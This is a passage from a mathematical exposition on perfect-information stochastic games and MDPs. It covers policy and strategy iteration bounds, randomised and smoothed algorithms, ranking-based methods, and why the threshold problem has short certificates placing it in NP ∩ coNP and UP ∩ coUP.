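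(mn/(1 − β)) · log(n/(1 − β))

switches. The size of the rewards does not matter, but the bound is large when β is close to 1. For the discount factor from the 2026 bound for the seven-state game, 1/(1 − β) is about 17 billion, while the logarithm in the 2002 result is only about 24. Hansen and colleagues later removed the factor n from the bound for policy iteration.

In a deterministic MDP, which has no random states, the simplex method is fast for every discount factor. Under any pure stationary strategy, the token follows a path into a cycle and stays there. Moves on a path have a flux between 1 and n, and moves on a cycle have a flux between 1/(1 − β) and n/(1 − β). Within each group, the largest flux is at most n times the smallest. Post and Ye use this bound to prove that Dantzig's rule needs at most a constant times n³m²(log n)² switches.

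Policy iteration, by contrast, can need exponentially many rounds on deterministic MDPs. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) gives examples with at most two moves per state. The strategies in these examples encode binary numbers, and the method counts upwards one number at a time. A counter with 30 binary digits needs 3,549 states and passes through about a billion strategies. Earlier exponential examples relied on random states, and many researchers had expected a low bound for deterministic MDPs. The new examples do not contradict Ye's theorem for a fixed discount factor, because their discount factor is exponentially close to 1. Zhong and Ye prove a similar result for the mean payoff.

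The slowdown comes from changing the strategy's choices at many states at once. Each switch would be an improvement if the rest of the strategy stayed the same, but policy iteration does not coordinate the switches. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) cites a 2023 result that policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs with random states even after small random changes to the rewards.

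For MDPs in general and for linear programming, the question remained open until 24 November 2026, when OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Stephen Smale had included the linear programming question in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. The programs above have at most two unknowns per state and a few constraints per arrow, and finding the states of value zero involves no arithmetic. The new algorithm therefore solves MDPs with any of the three payoffs in strongly polynomial time, even if the discount factor is part of the input.

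OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which would have guaranteed a reasonably short route between any two corners of the region that a linear program defines. Huiberts points out that a simplex method that only visits corners therefore can't run in polynomial time on all linear programs. This does not rule out a fast simplex method for discounted MDPs, because any two pure stationary strategies differ at no more than n states and so are at most n switches apart. It is hard to choose the right switches without knowing the optimal strategy, and Post and Ye list several rules for choosing them that can take exponentially many steps.

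The linear programs above work only when one player's strategy is fixed, so solving them does not by itself solve the two-player game. Kalai (2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for that game as a separate result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

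## How far does the theorem narrow the search?

The theorem leaves finitely many strategies to consider, but usually far too many to try one by one. A player with two moves at each of 50 states has 2⁵⁰ pure stationary strategies, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years to try them all, and ten more such states would multiply this time by 1,024. In a game with n states, each move leads to one of at most n states, so Asadi and colleagues use nⁿ as an upper limit on the number of strategies.

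But each of these strategies is short. With two moves per state, a strategy needs one binary digit per state, so 50 digits describe any of the 2⁵⁰ strategies. In a game with 1,000 states, ten binary digits can identify the state a move leads to, so 10,000 digits describe any pure stationary strategy. Similarly, the wedding in the first section has an enormous number of possible seating plans, but each plan fits on a page.

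### The values are short too

Cramer's rule, which the previous section used to bound the denominators of the values, gives a much smaller bound for simple stochastic games. Suppose both players fix pure stationary strategies and each random state has two equally likely successors. From a player's state, the fixed moves lead to a random state, to a final state or round a cycle forever, so we only need unknowns for the random states. We set the value to 0 wherever the token can no longer reach the target. Each of the k remaining random states has an equation such as x₁ = (x₂ + x₃)/2, which we double to get whole-number coefficients.

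By Cramer's rule, every value is a whole number divided by the determinant D of this system. Let I be the identity matrix, and let P be the k × k matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that, after leaving random state i, the token's next random state is j. Then D = 2ᵏ · det(I − P), and we can show that det(I − P) is at most 1.

The inverse of I − P is I + P + P² + …, whose entries are expected numbers of visits. Let P′ be the table without the first random state. Cramer's rule gives

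(expected visits to the first state, starting there) = det(I − P′)/det(I − P).

The start counts as a visit, so the left-hand side is at least 1, and therefore det(I − P) ≤ det(I − P′). We can remove states this way until none are left, at which point the determinant is 1. So D is at most 2ᵏ, and the denominator of a value has at most k + 1 binary digits. Condon's 1992 argument relies on a bound of this kind. *Solving Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices* (Gimbert and Horn, 2009) describes the values in Condon's argument as rational numbers of linear size.

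For other probabilities, we multiply each equation by the common denominator of the probabilities at that state. D is then at most the product of these denominators, and writing out this product takes no more space than the description of the game. In the seven-state game, the product is 5 × 4 × 5 = 100. If Max always chooses b and Min always chooses s, a token that starts at s visits s twice on average. The determinant of I − P is therefore 1/2, so D = 100 × 1/2 = 50, and the value of s is 25/50.

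Discounting by β = p/q adds a factor of q to the value's denominator for every state, and fractional rewards add their common denominator as a further factor. In a game without random states, the mean-payoff value is the average reward on a cycle of at most n arrows, so its denominator is at most n when the rewards are whole numbers. *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* notes that the values in all these games, with or without chance, are comparable in length to the input.

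With these bounds, we know when to stop the repeated halving from the first section. In the seven-state game, 14 threshold tests narrow the value to an interval of width 1/16,384, which is less than 1/100² and so leaves only one candidate. With 50 fair coins, about 100 tests are enough, so the difficulty lies in carrying out each test.

### The four pairs of strategies

The seven-state game has only four pairs of pure stationary strategies, so we can list them all. Each cell gives the probabilities of reaching the target from a and from b:

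| | Min moves from b to s | Min moves from b to t |
|---|---|---|
| **Max moves from a to r** | (0.8, 0.65) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| **Max moves from a to b** | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.6) |

The solution is the top right cell. If Max changes rows, the first number falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the second stays the same. If Min changes columns, the first number stays the same and the second rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Neither player gains by changing, so this cell is a *saddle point*. The top left cell is a saddle point if the game starts at a, but not if it starts at b.

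An ordinary table of payoffs may not have a saddle point. Raghavan's table in the second section has none, so the players have to randomise. The theorem guarantees that a table built from a perfect-information stochastic game has a cell that is a saddle point for every starting state.

If both players have 50 binary choices, the table has 2¹⁰⁰ cells. Linear programming finds Min's best cell in a given row in polynomial time, so we can solve the game with 2⁵⁰ such calculations, one per row, without filling in every cell. If Min has fewer strategies than Max, we can search the columns instead. With ten binary choices for Min, that takes 1,024 calculations, however many choices Max has.

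### Strategy iteration

*Strategy iteration*, the two-player form of policy iteration, uses the result for one row to choose the next. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp introduced a version for mean-payoff games in 1966. In a discounted game, we start with any pure stationary strategy for Max and repeat these steps:

1. Find Min's best response to Max's strategy, and the value v(x) that results from each state x.
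2. At each of Max's states, calculate what every move offers, R(x, y) + βv(y), and compare it with v(x).
3. Switch to the best move wherever one offers more than v(x), and keep the current move elsewhere.
4. Stop if nothing has changed.

For the seven-state game, we drop the rewards and set β = 1. Suppose Max starts by moving from a to b. Min's best response is s, which gives a value of 0.5 at both a and b. Moving from a to r gives 0.8, so Max switches. Min's best response is now t, and the values become 0.8 at a and 0.6 at b. Moving back to b would give Max only 0.6, so the method stops at the saddle point.

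To prove that every round improves Max's strategy, let v be the list of values before the switches and v′ the list after them. Let T′ be Shapley's operator for the game in which Max uses the new strategy and Min uses a best response to it. We compare T′v with v:

- At Max's states, the new move offers at least v(x), and strictly more wherever Max switched.
- At Min's states, v(x) is the least that any move offers, because Min was already playing a best response. Min's new move therefore offers at least v(x).
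- At random states, the two are equal.

So v ≤ T′v at every state. Applying T′ again and again preserves the inequality, as it did for the linear program in the previous section, and gives

v ≤ T′v ≤ (T′)²v ≤ … → v′.

No value falls, and the value rises at every state where Max switched. So the method never repeats a strategy, and it must stop because there are finitely many. When it stops, Max has no move worth more than v(x) at any state x, and Min has none worth less. The list v then satisfies the optimality equations, so both strategies are optimal. The same proof works for stopping games.

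The proof also works if Max makes only some of the improving switches, which can be better than making all of them. Zwick, in *Improved subexponential analysis*, mentions games in which making all the switches together gains less than making any one of them alone.

The mean payoff requires a change to the method. Suppose Max owns two states and can stay at either for a reward of 0, or cross to the other for a reward of 1. If Max always stays, the average is 0. Crossing from just one state leaves it at 0, because the token then stays at the other, but crossing from both raises it to 1. To avoid getting stuck when no single switch raises the average, the method also compares the correction h from the third section whenever the averages tie. The first crossing raises h by 1, so it counts as an improvement.

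### How many rounds does it take?

For a fixed discount factor β, Hansen and colleagues prove that strategy iteration needs only polynomially many rounds. Each round brings the values at least as close to optimal as a step of value iteration would. Here v and v′ are the values before and after the round, and Tv is the result of one step of value iteration from v. At Max's states, the new move is the best one under v, and v′ is at least v, so v′(x) is at least (Tv)(x). At Min's states, every move gives at least (Tv)(x) under v, and therefore also under v′. Each round thus multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most β.

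As in the argument for Dantzig's rule in the previous section, some move in the current strategy accounts for a large share of the remaining distance. Once the distance has shrunk enough, that move can never return. If there are n states and m moves in total, the method needs at most

(m + 1) · (1 + log(n²/(1 − β))/log(1/β))

rounds. For 100 states with two moves each and β = 0.9, this is about 22,000 rounds. If Max owns half of the states, there are 2⁵⁰ strategies to choose from. But the bound grows to about six trillion rounds when β is within one billionth of 1, and undiscounted games can require discount factors much closer to 1 than that.

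Without a fixed discount factor, strategy iteration can take exponentially many rounds. Oliver Friedmann proved this in 2009 with parity games on which it acts as a binary counter, and John Fearnley extended the result to undiscounted MDPs in 2010. Both results are for the version that makes the best switch at every state.

In 2026, Disser, Loho and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds for Ranking-Based Pivot Rules*, ruled out whole classes of rules for choosing one switch at a time, grouped by the information the rules use. In one class, a rule numbers all the moves in advance and then uses only the order of the improving ones. It might always take the first improving move, or alternate between the first and the second. On some parity games, every deterministic rule of this kind needs more than polynomially many steps, even with a limited amount of memory. The memory limit is just below the size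 N of the game, and it can't be much higher, because with N memory settings any particular game has a rule that solves it in linear time, for example by following a list of choices made for that game.

The second result covers deterministic rules without memory that may also rank the improving moves by their gain and by how much each would raise the sum of the values. These rankings are enough to apply Dantzig's rule and the rule that always takes the largest increase. On some MDPs, all such rules need a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than an exponential. Neither result covers rules that use the actual sizes of the gains or make random choices.

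Strategy iteration is fast at any discount factor for some games without random states. Mei, Sun and Ye (2026), in *The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial*, study games in which no cycle contains moves of both players. Chess is an example if we treat every position as belonging to a later stage than the one before. For these games, a version of strategy iteration based on the simplex method takes at most a constant times n⁶m⁴(log n)⁴ steps, even though it doesn't use this structure. An algorithm that does can work backwards through groups of states that each belong to one player, solving an MDP for each group. This reduces the bound to a constant times n³m²(log n)².

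### Choosing switches at random

Random choices give a much better bound for games in general. Walter Ludwig found the first such algorithm in 1995 by adapting a randomised method for linear programming. The version now called Random-Action-Removal picks at random a move that Max's current strategy doesn't use, removes it from the game, and solves the smaller game by the same method. It then puts the move back. If switching to that move brings no improvement, the strategy found for the smaller game is optimal for the whole game. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the switch and runs again on the whole game from the improved strategy.

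Suppose Max has n states with two moves each. Removing a move leaves no choice at its state, so the first run deals with only n − 1 states. Most of the second run's work may already be done, even though it covers all n states. To see why, we put all of Max's strategies in a single order in which every improving switch leads upwards. For each of the n unused moves, we find the best strategy that avoids it, and we rank the moves by these strategies, from worst to best.

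If the algorithm removed the move with rank i and then switched to it, Max's strategy is now better than any strategy that avoids this move or any lower-ranked move. Strategies only improve from here on, so Max will never give up any of these i moves. The choices at their states are settled, although the algorithm doesn't know which states they are, and only n − i states remain to be decided.

The rank i is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n. If F(n) is the bound on the expected number of strategies the method visits, then

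F(n) = F(n − 1) + (F(n − 1) + F(n − 2) + … + F(0))/n, with F(0) = 1.

This gives 2, 3.5 and about 5.7 for one, two and three states. F(n) is less than e^(2√n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. For n = 50, F(n) is at most about 1.4 million, while there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ strategies.

In July 2026, Zwick extended this kind of bound to games with more than two moves per state. Earlier analyses borrowed their argument from linear programming and did not use the fact that a strategy uses exactly one move at each state. Using this fact gives a bound of e^(2√(m − n)), where m is the total number of Max's moves. With 50 states and three moves at each, the bound is about 490 million, while Max has about 7 × 10²³ strategies. When there are many more moves than states, Zwick's main bound is better still, with an exponent of at most a constant times √(n · ln(m/n)).

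A more complicated algorithm from 2015 already had a bound of this form, but with worse constants. Random-Action-Removal was the fastest known general method in July 2026, before the polynomial-time results later that year.

### Ranking the random states

If a simple stochastic game has few random states, we can search through rankings of these states instead of searching through strategies. Gimbert and Horn observe that between visits to random states, the players only compete over which random state the token reaches next. If we know which random states are better for Max, we can work out both players' moves without using probabilities.

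Suppose we have ranked the random states, with the target above them all and the losing sink below. We start with a set containing only the target and add the random states one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest. After each addition, we also add every Max state with a move into the set and every Min state whose moves all lead into it, until no more qualify. Max moves towards the highest-ranked random state Max can force the token to reach, and Min keeps the token out of the higher-ranked part for as long as possible.

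In the seven-state game, suppose we rank the states r, s, t from best to worst. State a joins the set right after r because Max can move from a to r. State b joins only after t because Min can avoid r and s. So Max moves to r and Min moves to t. The resulting probabilities of winning are 0.8 from r, 0.65 from s and 0.6 from t, which agree with the ranking. If we use the ranking s, t, r instead, both a and b join after t, so Max moves to b and Min moves to t. We reject this ranking because r then has the highest probability of winning, although we ranked it last.

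A ranking can agree with the values it produces and still not give optimal strategies, as in this simplified version of an example by Gimbert and Horn. Max can move to a fair coin toss or to a state of Min. Min can then move to c, where Max wins with probability 3/5, or to a random state d that always leads back to Max's state. Suppose we rank d first, then c, then the coin. Min avoids d and moves to c, so Max moves to Min's state. The values are 3/5 for d and c and 1/2 for the coin, which agree with the ranking. But Min can do better against this strategy by moving to d every time, because the token then never reaches the target.

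Gimbert and Horn therefore add a second condition, that every random state must have some chance of leading directly to a higher-ranked part of the game. In the example, d does not meet this condition. When Max follows a ranking that meets it, the token can reach the target from any state other than the losing sink. The chance of this within a fixed number of steps has a positive lower bound, so play is certain to end. The proof for stopping games then shows that the strategies are optimal if the values also agree with the ranking.

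At least one ranking always passes both tests, so with k random states we need to check at most k! rankings. For five random states, that is 120 rankings, even if each player has 2⁵⁰ strategies. Each check only requires solving a system of at most k linear equations, and we don't have to convert the game into a stopping game first. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but 20 random states have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings.

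We can also try to improve a ranking step by step. The obvious method, which repeatedly re-ranks the random states by their values under the current ranking, can fail. Gimbert and Horn give a game with three random states in which it alternates forever between two wrong rankings, because both players' strategies change at once. Their corrected method keeps Max's strategy fixed, finds Min's best response, and ranks the random states by the resulting values. As in strategy iteration, Max's values never fall. Starting from one of the two wrong rankings, this method finds the right one in a single round. Gimbert and Horn knew of no examples that force it to take many rounds, but could prove only an upper bound of k! rounds.

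Searching through rankings does not make mean-payoff games without random states easy. Players in these games also care about the rewards they collect along the way, and turning such a game into a simple stochastic game adds many random states.

### Games with slightly random rewards

Strategy iteration is usually fast in practice, despite the exponential examples. *Smoothed analysis* is an attempt to explain this by testing whether the bad cases survive small random changes. An adversary chooses the game, with rewards between −1 and 1, and we then add a little random noise to each reward. An algorithm runs in smoothed polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the noise level.

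For games without random states, *Smoothed analysis of deterministic discounted and mean-payoff games* proved in 2024 that a version of strategy iteration achieves this with high probability. According to Asadi and colleagues, the proof covers only games in which every state has the same mean-payoff value. In October 2026, they removed this restriction and proved that the average running time is also polynomial. The average is harder to bound because a few very slow cases can dominate it. If one game in a million takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the average is enormous even if the algorithm solves all the others quickly.

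Their algorithm solves the game for a series of discount factors, 1 − 1/eᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. After each one, it checks whether the resulting strategies are also optimal for the original payoff. The check succeeds at the latest when the discount factor passes the Blackwell threshold, so the algorithm is fast unless the threshold is extremely close to 1.

A threshold that close to 1 requires a near tie between two moves, or between the long-run averages from two states. Noise makes both unlikely. If every reward is fixed except the one on a particular arrow, that arrow comes within δ of a tie only if its reward falls in an interval of length 2δ. The probability of this is at most 2δ times the highest density of the noise. Asadi and colleagues use this bound and a similar one for the averages to show that the probability of a threshold above 1 − 1/x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x.

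If the threshold is above 1 − 1/x, the algorithm may need about x rounds, so the average could be very large without a cap on the number of rounds. The algorithm never needs many more rounds than the number of strategies, which is at most nⁿ. With this cap, the average grows roughly in proportion to ln(nⁿ) = n ln n, apart from factors polynomial in the size of the game and the noise level.

This approach fails with random states because noise in the rewards doesn't change the probabilities. In the eleven-state example from the third section, where ten heads in a row lead to a trap, changing every reward by 1% of its range hardly affects the discount factor at which staying put becomes better. Each additional coin toss still roughly halves the distance between that discount factor and 1. Christ and Yannakakis's 2023 result on policy iteration, from the previous section, holds even if someone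 chooses the small reward changes to help the method. But it covers only the rule that makes the best switch at every state, so policy iteration with other rules might still run in smoothed polynomial time.

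## Why does this place the decision problem in both NP and coNP?

Finding an optimal strategy among exponentially many can take very long, but checking a given strategy is easy. A good strategy for Max proves that the value is at least the threshold c, and a good strategy for Min proves that it is below c. So "yes" and "no" answers to the threshold problem both have short certificates.

### Two procedures

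To prove a "yes", we write down a pure stationary strategy for Max. The verifier deletes Max's other moves, solves Min's remaining MDP by linear programming, and accepts if Min can't bring the payoff from the starting state below c. To prove a "no", we write down a pure stationary strategy for Min. The verifier deletes Min's other moves, solves Max's remaining MDP, and accepts if Max's best response earns less than c.

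Neither procedure ever confirms a wrong answer. If the first one accepts, Max has a strategy that earns at least c against Min's best response. In an MDP, no strategy with memory or randomness does better than the best pure stationary one, so Max earns at least c against every strategy of Min, and the value is at least c. Max's strategy doesn't have to be optimal, because any strategy of Max gives a lower bound on the value, though possibly a weak one. Likewise, any strategy of Min gives an upper bound.

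Every correct answer also has a certificate. If the value is at least c, Max's optimal pure stationary strategy guarantees Max at least the value, so it passes the first test. If the value is below c, Min's optimal pure stationary strategy prevents Max from getting more than the value, so it passes the second.

Papers often present the same proof in terms of a machine that guesses a strategy and then checks it. The guessed strategy is the certificate, and no real computer has to guess it.

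In the seven-state game, each player has two pure stationary strategies, so there are four possible certificates. If the game starts at b, they prove the following:

| Certificate | Opponent's best response | Max's chance of winning from b | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max moves from a to r | Min moves from b to t | 0.6 | "yes" for every c up to 0.6 |
| Max moves from a to b | Min moves from b to s | 0.5 | "yes" for every c up to 0.5 |
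| Min moves from b to t | either move | 0.6 | "no" for every c above 0.6 |
| Min moves from b to s | Max moves from a to r | 0.65 | "no" for every c above 0.65 |

For c = 0.55, Max's move to r proves that the answer is yes, because Min cannot then reduce Max's probability of winning below 0.6. The verifier rejects Max's move to b, because Min can then reduce that probability to 0.5, but this rejection doesn't make the answer no. For c = 0.62, Min's move to t proves that the answer is no. Min's move to s doesn't prove this, because Max can respond with r and win with probability 0.65.

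Condon's result in *The complexity of stochastic games* covers simple stochastic games. Zwick and Paterson (1996) gave the proof for mean-payoff games without random states in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, using two procedures, and noted that Karzanov and Lebedev had made similar observations. Their verifier doesn't need linear programming because, once Max's strategy is fixed, Min only has to steer the token to the reachable cycle with the lowest average reward. An algorithm by Richard Karp finds this cycle in time proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows.

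### The four facts behind the proof

The proof uses four facts: the game has a value, both players have optimal strategies that are pure and stationary, these strategies have short descriptions, and MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. The first two ensure that every right answer has a certificate, the third keeps the certificate short, and the fourth lets the verifier run in polynomial time. Each of these facts can fail in other games.

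If a game has no value, a "no" answer may have no certificate. Suppose both players secretly write down a whole number, and the larger number wins. However Max randomises, Min can pick a number so large that Max almost certainly loses. Max therefore can't guarantee a winning probability of 1/2, and the answer is no. But Max can do the same to Min, so Min has no strategy that would certify this answer by keeping Max's winning probability below 1/2.

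A game can also have a value that no strategy attains. In the Big Match from the fourth section, the value is 1/2, but every strategy of Max guarantees less, so no strategy of Max can be used to prove that the value is at least 1/2.

If optimal strategies need randomness, we may be unable to write them down exactly. In the game with simultaneous moves whose value is √2 − 1, Max's optimal strategy chooses heads with probability √2 − 1, which is irrational. Max can use a nearby fraction to guarantee a threshold slightly below the value, but the fraction needs more digits as the threshold gets closer to the value. Discounted games with simultaneous moves can even encode the question of whether a sum of many square roots exceeds a given whole number.

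Memory can make a strategy too long to write down, sometimes for only one player. Consider games without random states in which Max wins only if two parity conditions both hold. Max may need exponentially many memory settings to satisfy both. Min wins by breaking either condition, a goal that is shift-invariant and submixing, so by the theorem of Gimbert and Kelmendi Min still has an optimal pure stationary strategy. The proof therefore works only for "no" answers, which places the problem in coNP. Mayr, Schewe and colleagues (2021) mention in *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP* that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in coNP.

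Finally, a short certificate helps only if the verifier can quickly find the opponent's best response. Suppose Max has no choices, and Min wins by moving the token through every state exactly once and then back to the start. If such a tour exists, Min can follow it with a pure stationary strategy, which is a short proof that Max loses. If none exists, Max wins with the only strategy available. But to confirm this, the verifier would have to rule out every possible tour, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

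The number of moves, by contrast, doesn't matter as long as each move has a short description. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) extends the model by letting a player also choose the probabilities of the next random draw from a region defined by linear inequalities. The players only need to consider the region's corners, but there can be exponentially many. The threshold problem still lies in NP and coNP because a strategy consists of only one corner per state. For the mean payoff, the proof requires that the token can travel between any two states whatever strategies the players choose.

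### The values as a certificate

Condon's proof used a different certificate, the list of all the values. According to *Simple Stochastic Games with Few Random Vertices are Easy to Solve* (Gimbert and Horn, 2008), the proof turns the game into a stopping game, guesses the value of every state, and checks the optimality equations. These equations have exactly one solution in a stopping or discounted game, so a list that satisfies them must be the list of values. The verifier then only has to compare the starting state's value with c.

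For the seven-state game, the list from the second section, with 3/5 at b, proves both that the answer is yes for c = 0.55 and that it is no for c = 0.62. The verifier computes only one maximum, minimum or average per state and doesn't need a linear program. The list is short because the values have denominators of limited size, as the previous section showed.

The verifier can also calculate the list itself. In *Polytopal Stochastic Games*, the certificate consists of one strategy for each player. The verifier solves the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain and checks whether the solution satisfies the optimality equations.

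Both methods can fail if the optimality equations have more than one solution. In the third section's example where Min owns x and y, the list with 1/2 at both states satisfies the equations and gives the values when Min always chooses the coin toss. But the true value is 0, so a verifier that accepted this list would wrongly answer "yes" for c = 1/2. A certificate that fixes only Max's strategy avoids this error, because the verifier then solves Min's MDP and finds the value 0.

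If play could go on forever, we first turn the game into a stopping game, as in the third section. This can only lower Max's chance of winning. Dieckelmann chooses a stopping probability small enough that the value falls by at most half the smallest possible distance between the threshold and a value above it. The original value is then above the threshold exactly when the new one is. To test whether the original value is at least c, we compare the new value with a number slightly below c. The new game's size is polynomial in the original's, though a game with 10 states and 16 arrows grows to 1,450 states.

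For mean-payoff games without random states, Zwick and Paterson give a certificate that the verifier can check with additions and comparisons alone. It consists of a set of states that includes the starting state, a number h(x) for each state x in the set, and a move for each of Max's states there. These moves and all of Min's moves from the set must lead back into the set, and each of them, from x to y, must satisfy

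h(x) + R(x, y) ≥ h(y) + c.

If we add up these inequalities around a cycle, the numbers h cancel, so the average reward on every cycle that Min can form is at least c.

Suppose Max's state x leads to y with reward 3. At y, Min can stay for a reward of 1 or return to x for a reward of −1. To prove that the value is at least 1, we set h(x) = 0 and h(y) = 2. The three inequalities are then 0 + 3 ≥ 2 + 1, 2 + 1 ≥ 2 + 1 and 2 − 1 ≥ 0 + 1, and all hold.

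### Unique certificates: UP and coUP

Several strategies can prove the same answer. In the table above, both of Max's moves prove that the value from b is at least 0.5. A larger game may have exponentially many such strategies. But only one list of numbers satisfies the optimality equations of a stopping or discounted game.

This places the threshold problem for these games in both *UP* and *coUP*. A problem is in UP, where U stands for "unambiguous", if some polynomial-time verifier accepts exactly one certificate for every "yes" instance and none for any "no" instance. The class coUP is defined the same way with "yes" and "no" exchanged. UP is part of NP, coUP is part of coNP, and P is part of both UP and coUP.

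Prime factors provide a similar certificate. We can settle whether a whole number has a prime factor below 1,000 by listing all its prime factors in increasing order. Every number has only one such list, and it proves the answer whether that is yes or no. For the list of values, the verifier must also require fractions in lowest terms, since 3/5 and 6/10 would otherwise count as different certificates.

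For undiscounted games that may go on forever, the certificate can be the list of values of a related discounted game whose discount factor is above the Blackwell threshold. The verifier checks the list and, at each state, picks a move that attains the maximum or minimum. These moves are also optimal in the original game, so the verifier can find the original values by solving the equations of a Markov chain. The certificate is still unique because a formula fixes the discount factor in advance.

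*Deciding the Winner in Parity Games is in UP ∩ co-UP* (Jurdziński, 1998) uses this kind of argument for games without random states. To turn a parity game with n states into a mean-payoff game, we give each visit to a state with priority p a reward of nᵖ if p is even and −nᵖ if p is odd. On a cycle of at most n states, the reward for the highest priority then outweighs the rewards for all lower priorities combined, so Max wins the parity game exactly when the mean payoff is at least 0. We can then turn the mean-payoff game into a discounted game, whose values are unique.

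*A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2011) gives a more direct way to turn a parity game without random states into a stopping game. Whenever the token is about to enter a state, the game ends at once with a small probability. Max then wins if the state's priority is even, and Min wins if it is odd. To set these probabilities, we go through the states from highest priority to lowest and give each a whole number j. The first state gets 4 if its priority is even or 5 if it is odd, and each later state gets the next larger number whose parity matches its priority. The game ends at a state with probability 1/2ʲ, so the probabilities for all states add up to at most 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 1/8.

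Suppose Max follows a winning strategy of the parity game, and Min also uses a pure stationary strategy. The token then follows a path into a cycle on which the highest priority is even. Let P be the chance of ending the game at the state with that priority. The odd priorities on the cycle are all lower, so the chances of ending the game at their states add up to at most P/2 + P/8 + P/32 + … = 2P/3. In each round of the cycle, Max wins with probability at least P and Min with probability at most 2P/3, so Max wins at least 3/5 of the games that end on the cycle. The game reaches the cycle with probability at least 7/8, so Max wins with probability at least 7/8 × 3/5 = 21/40. If Min has a winning strategy in the parity game, the same argument shows that Max wins with probability at most 19/40. The list of values of the stopping game is therefore a unique certificate for the winner of the parity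 game.

This argument relies on the token settling into a cycle, which need not happen with random states. For games with chance, Chatterjee and Fijalkow combine the uniqueness of the values with earlier conversions into simple stochastic games. They conclude that the threshold problem is in UP and coUP for all three payoffs considered here and for parity payoffs.

### Short certificates when Max needs unlimited memory

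In the *energy-parity games* from the fourth section, short certificates exist even though Max may have no winning strategy short enough to write down. Max has a supply of energy that each move raises or lowers, and wins if the energy never falls below 0 and the parity condition holds. Mayr and colleagues prove that deciding whether Max can win with probability one from a given starting energy is in NP and coNP. They leave other probability thresholds open, and mention that there may be no algorithm for them.

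In an example from their paper, Max repeatedly chooses between two routes. The first raises the energy by 1 with probability 2/3 and lowers it by 1 with probability 1/3. On the second, Min can either send the token back with the energy unchanged, or raise the energy by 1 while passing through a state whose odd priority outranks all others. Max can safely take the second route only when the energy is at least 2.

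Max can win by gambling whenever the energy is at least 3 and taking the second route when it is 2. If Min then keeps sending the token back without changing the energy, Max wins because only an even priority occurs. If Min raises the energy to 3, Max gambles again. Starting from energy n, repeated gambling eventually brings the energy down to 2 with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻². From 3, Max therefore has a 1/2 chance of never needing the second route again, so with probability one the odd priority occurs only finitely often.

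No strategy with finite memory is good enough for Max, because Max has to keep track of the energy, which can grow without limit. Suppose Min always raises the energy on the second route. A strategy with finite memory then either keeps returning to the second route, so the odd priority occurs infinitely often, or only gambles from some point on, so a long enough run of bad luck uses up the energy.

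Max's strategy can't serve as the certificate, so Mayr and colleagues divide Max's task into two simpler goals. *Gain* requires the parity condition to hold and the energy to stay above some fixed level, which may be negative. *Bailout* requires the energy never to fall below 0. It also requires that either the energy reaches arbitrarily high levels, or the parity condition holds and no drop in energy exceeds some fixed size. In the example, always gambling achieves Gain, and always taking the second route achieves Bailout.

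They prove that Max can win from a given energy exactly when Max can achieve Bailout from that energy without leaving a certain set of states. From every state in this set, given enough energy, Max can achieve whichever of Gain and Bailout Max chooses while staying inside the set. Max combines the two by playing for Gain while there is plenty of energy and switching to Bailout when it runs low.

For Gain, Min has an optimal pure stationary strategy, so a certificate for "no" can begin with that strategy. The verifier can't solve Max's remaining MDP with the usual linear program, so the proof relies on an earlier result that "no" answers for such MDPs also have short certificates. A certificate for "yes" describes a second game, only polynomially larger than the original, and a winning strategy for a simpler goal in that game. If the verifier confirms that the strategy wins, Max can achieve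 Gain in the original game. For Bailout, Mayr and colleagues convert the game into an energy-parity game without random states, whose decision problem earlier work had placed in NP and coNP.

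## What does membership in NP and coNP say about how hard the problem is?

Membership in both classes is strong evidence that the threshold problem is not among the hardest problems in NP, but it doesn't provide a fast algorithm. The problem is also at least as hard as every problem in P.

### Why the problem is almost certainly not NP-complete

A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, with each instance keeping the same answer. If the threshold problem were NP-complete, we could turn the wedding from the first section into a game and a threshold c, such that a seating plan exists exactly when the game's value is at least c. If no plan exists, the value is below c, and Min has a pure stationary strategy that proves it. This strategy would be a short proof that no seating plan exists, because anyone could repeat the translation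 and check the strategy.

The same would work for every problem in NP, so every "no" answer to such a problem would have a short certificate, and NP would be part of coNP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" shows that coNP would also be part of NP, so the two classes would be equal. The argument applies to any problem in both classes. It also works if the translation uses many threshold questions instead of one, since the certificate can then contain a strategy for each answer.

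Most complexity theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Dieckelmann, the consensus in 2007 was that the threshold problem is very likely not NP-complete. Because the problem also lies in UP and coUP, its NP-completeness would also imply that every problem in NP has a verifier with unique certificates.

### Short proofs without fast algorithms

Linear programming and primality testing both had short certificates for "yes" and "no" long before anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm.

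The linear program from the fifth section that finds Min's best response when Max moves from a to r maximises v_a + v_b subject to v_a = 4/5, v_b ≤ 1/4 + v_a/2 and v_b ≤ 3/5. Setting v_a to 4/5 and v_b to 3/5 proves that the sum can reach 7/5, and adding the first and third constraints proves that it can't exceed 7/5. By the duality theorem of the late 1940s, whenever a linear program has an optimum, some combination of its constraints gives a matching bound. Khachiyan's algorithm followed three decades later, in 1979.

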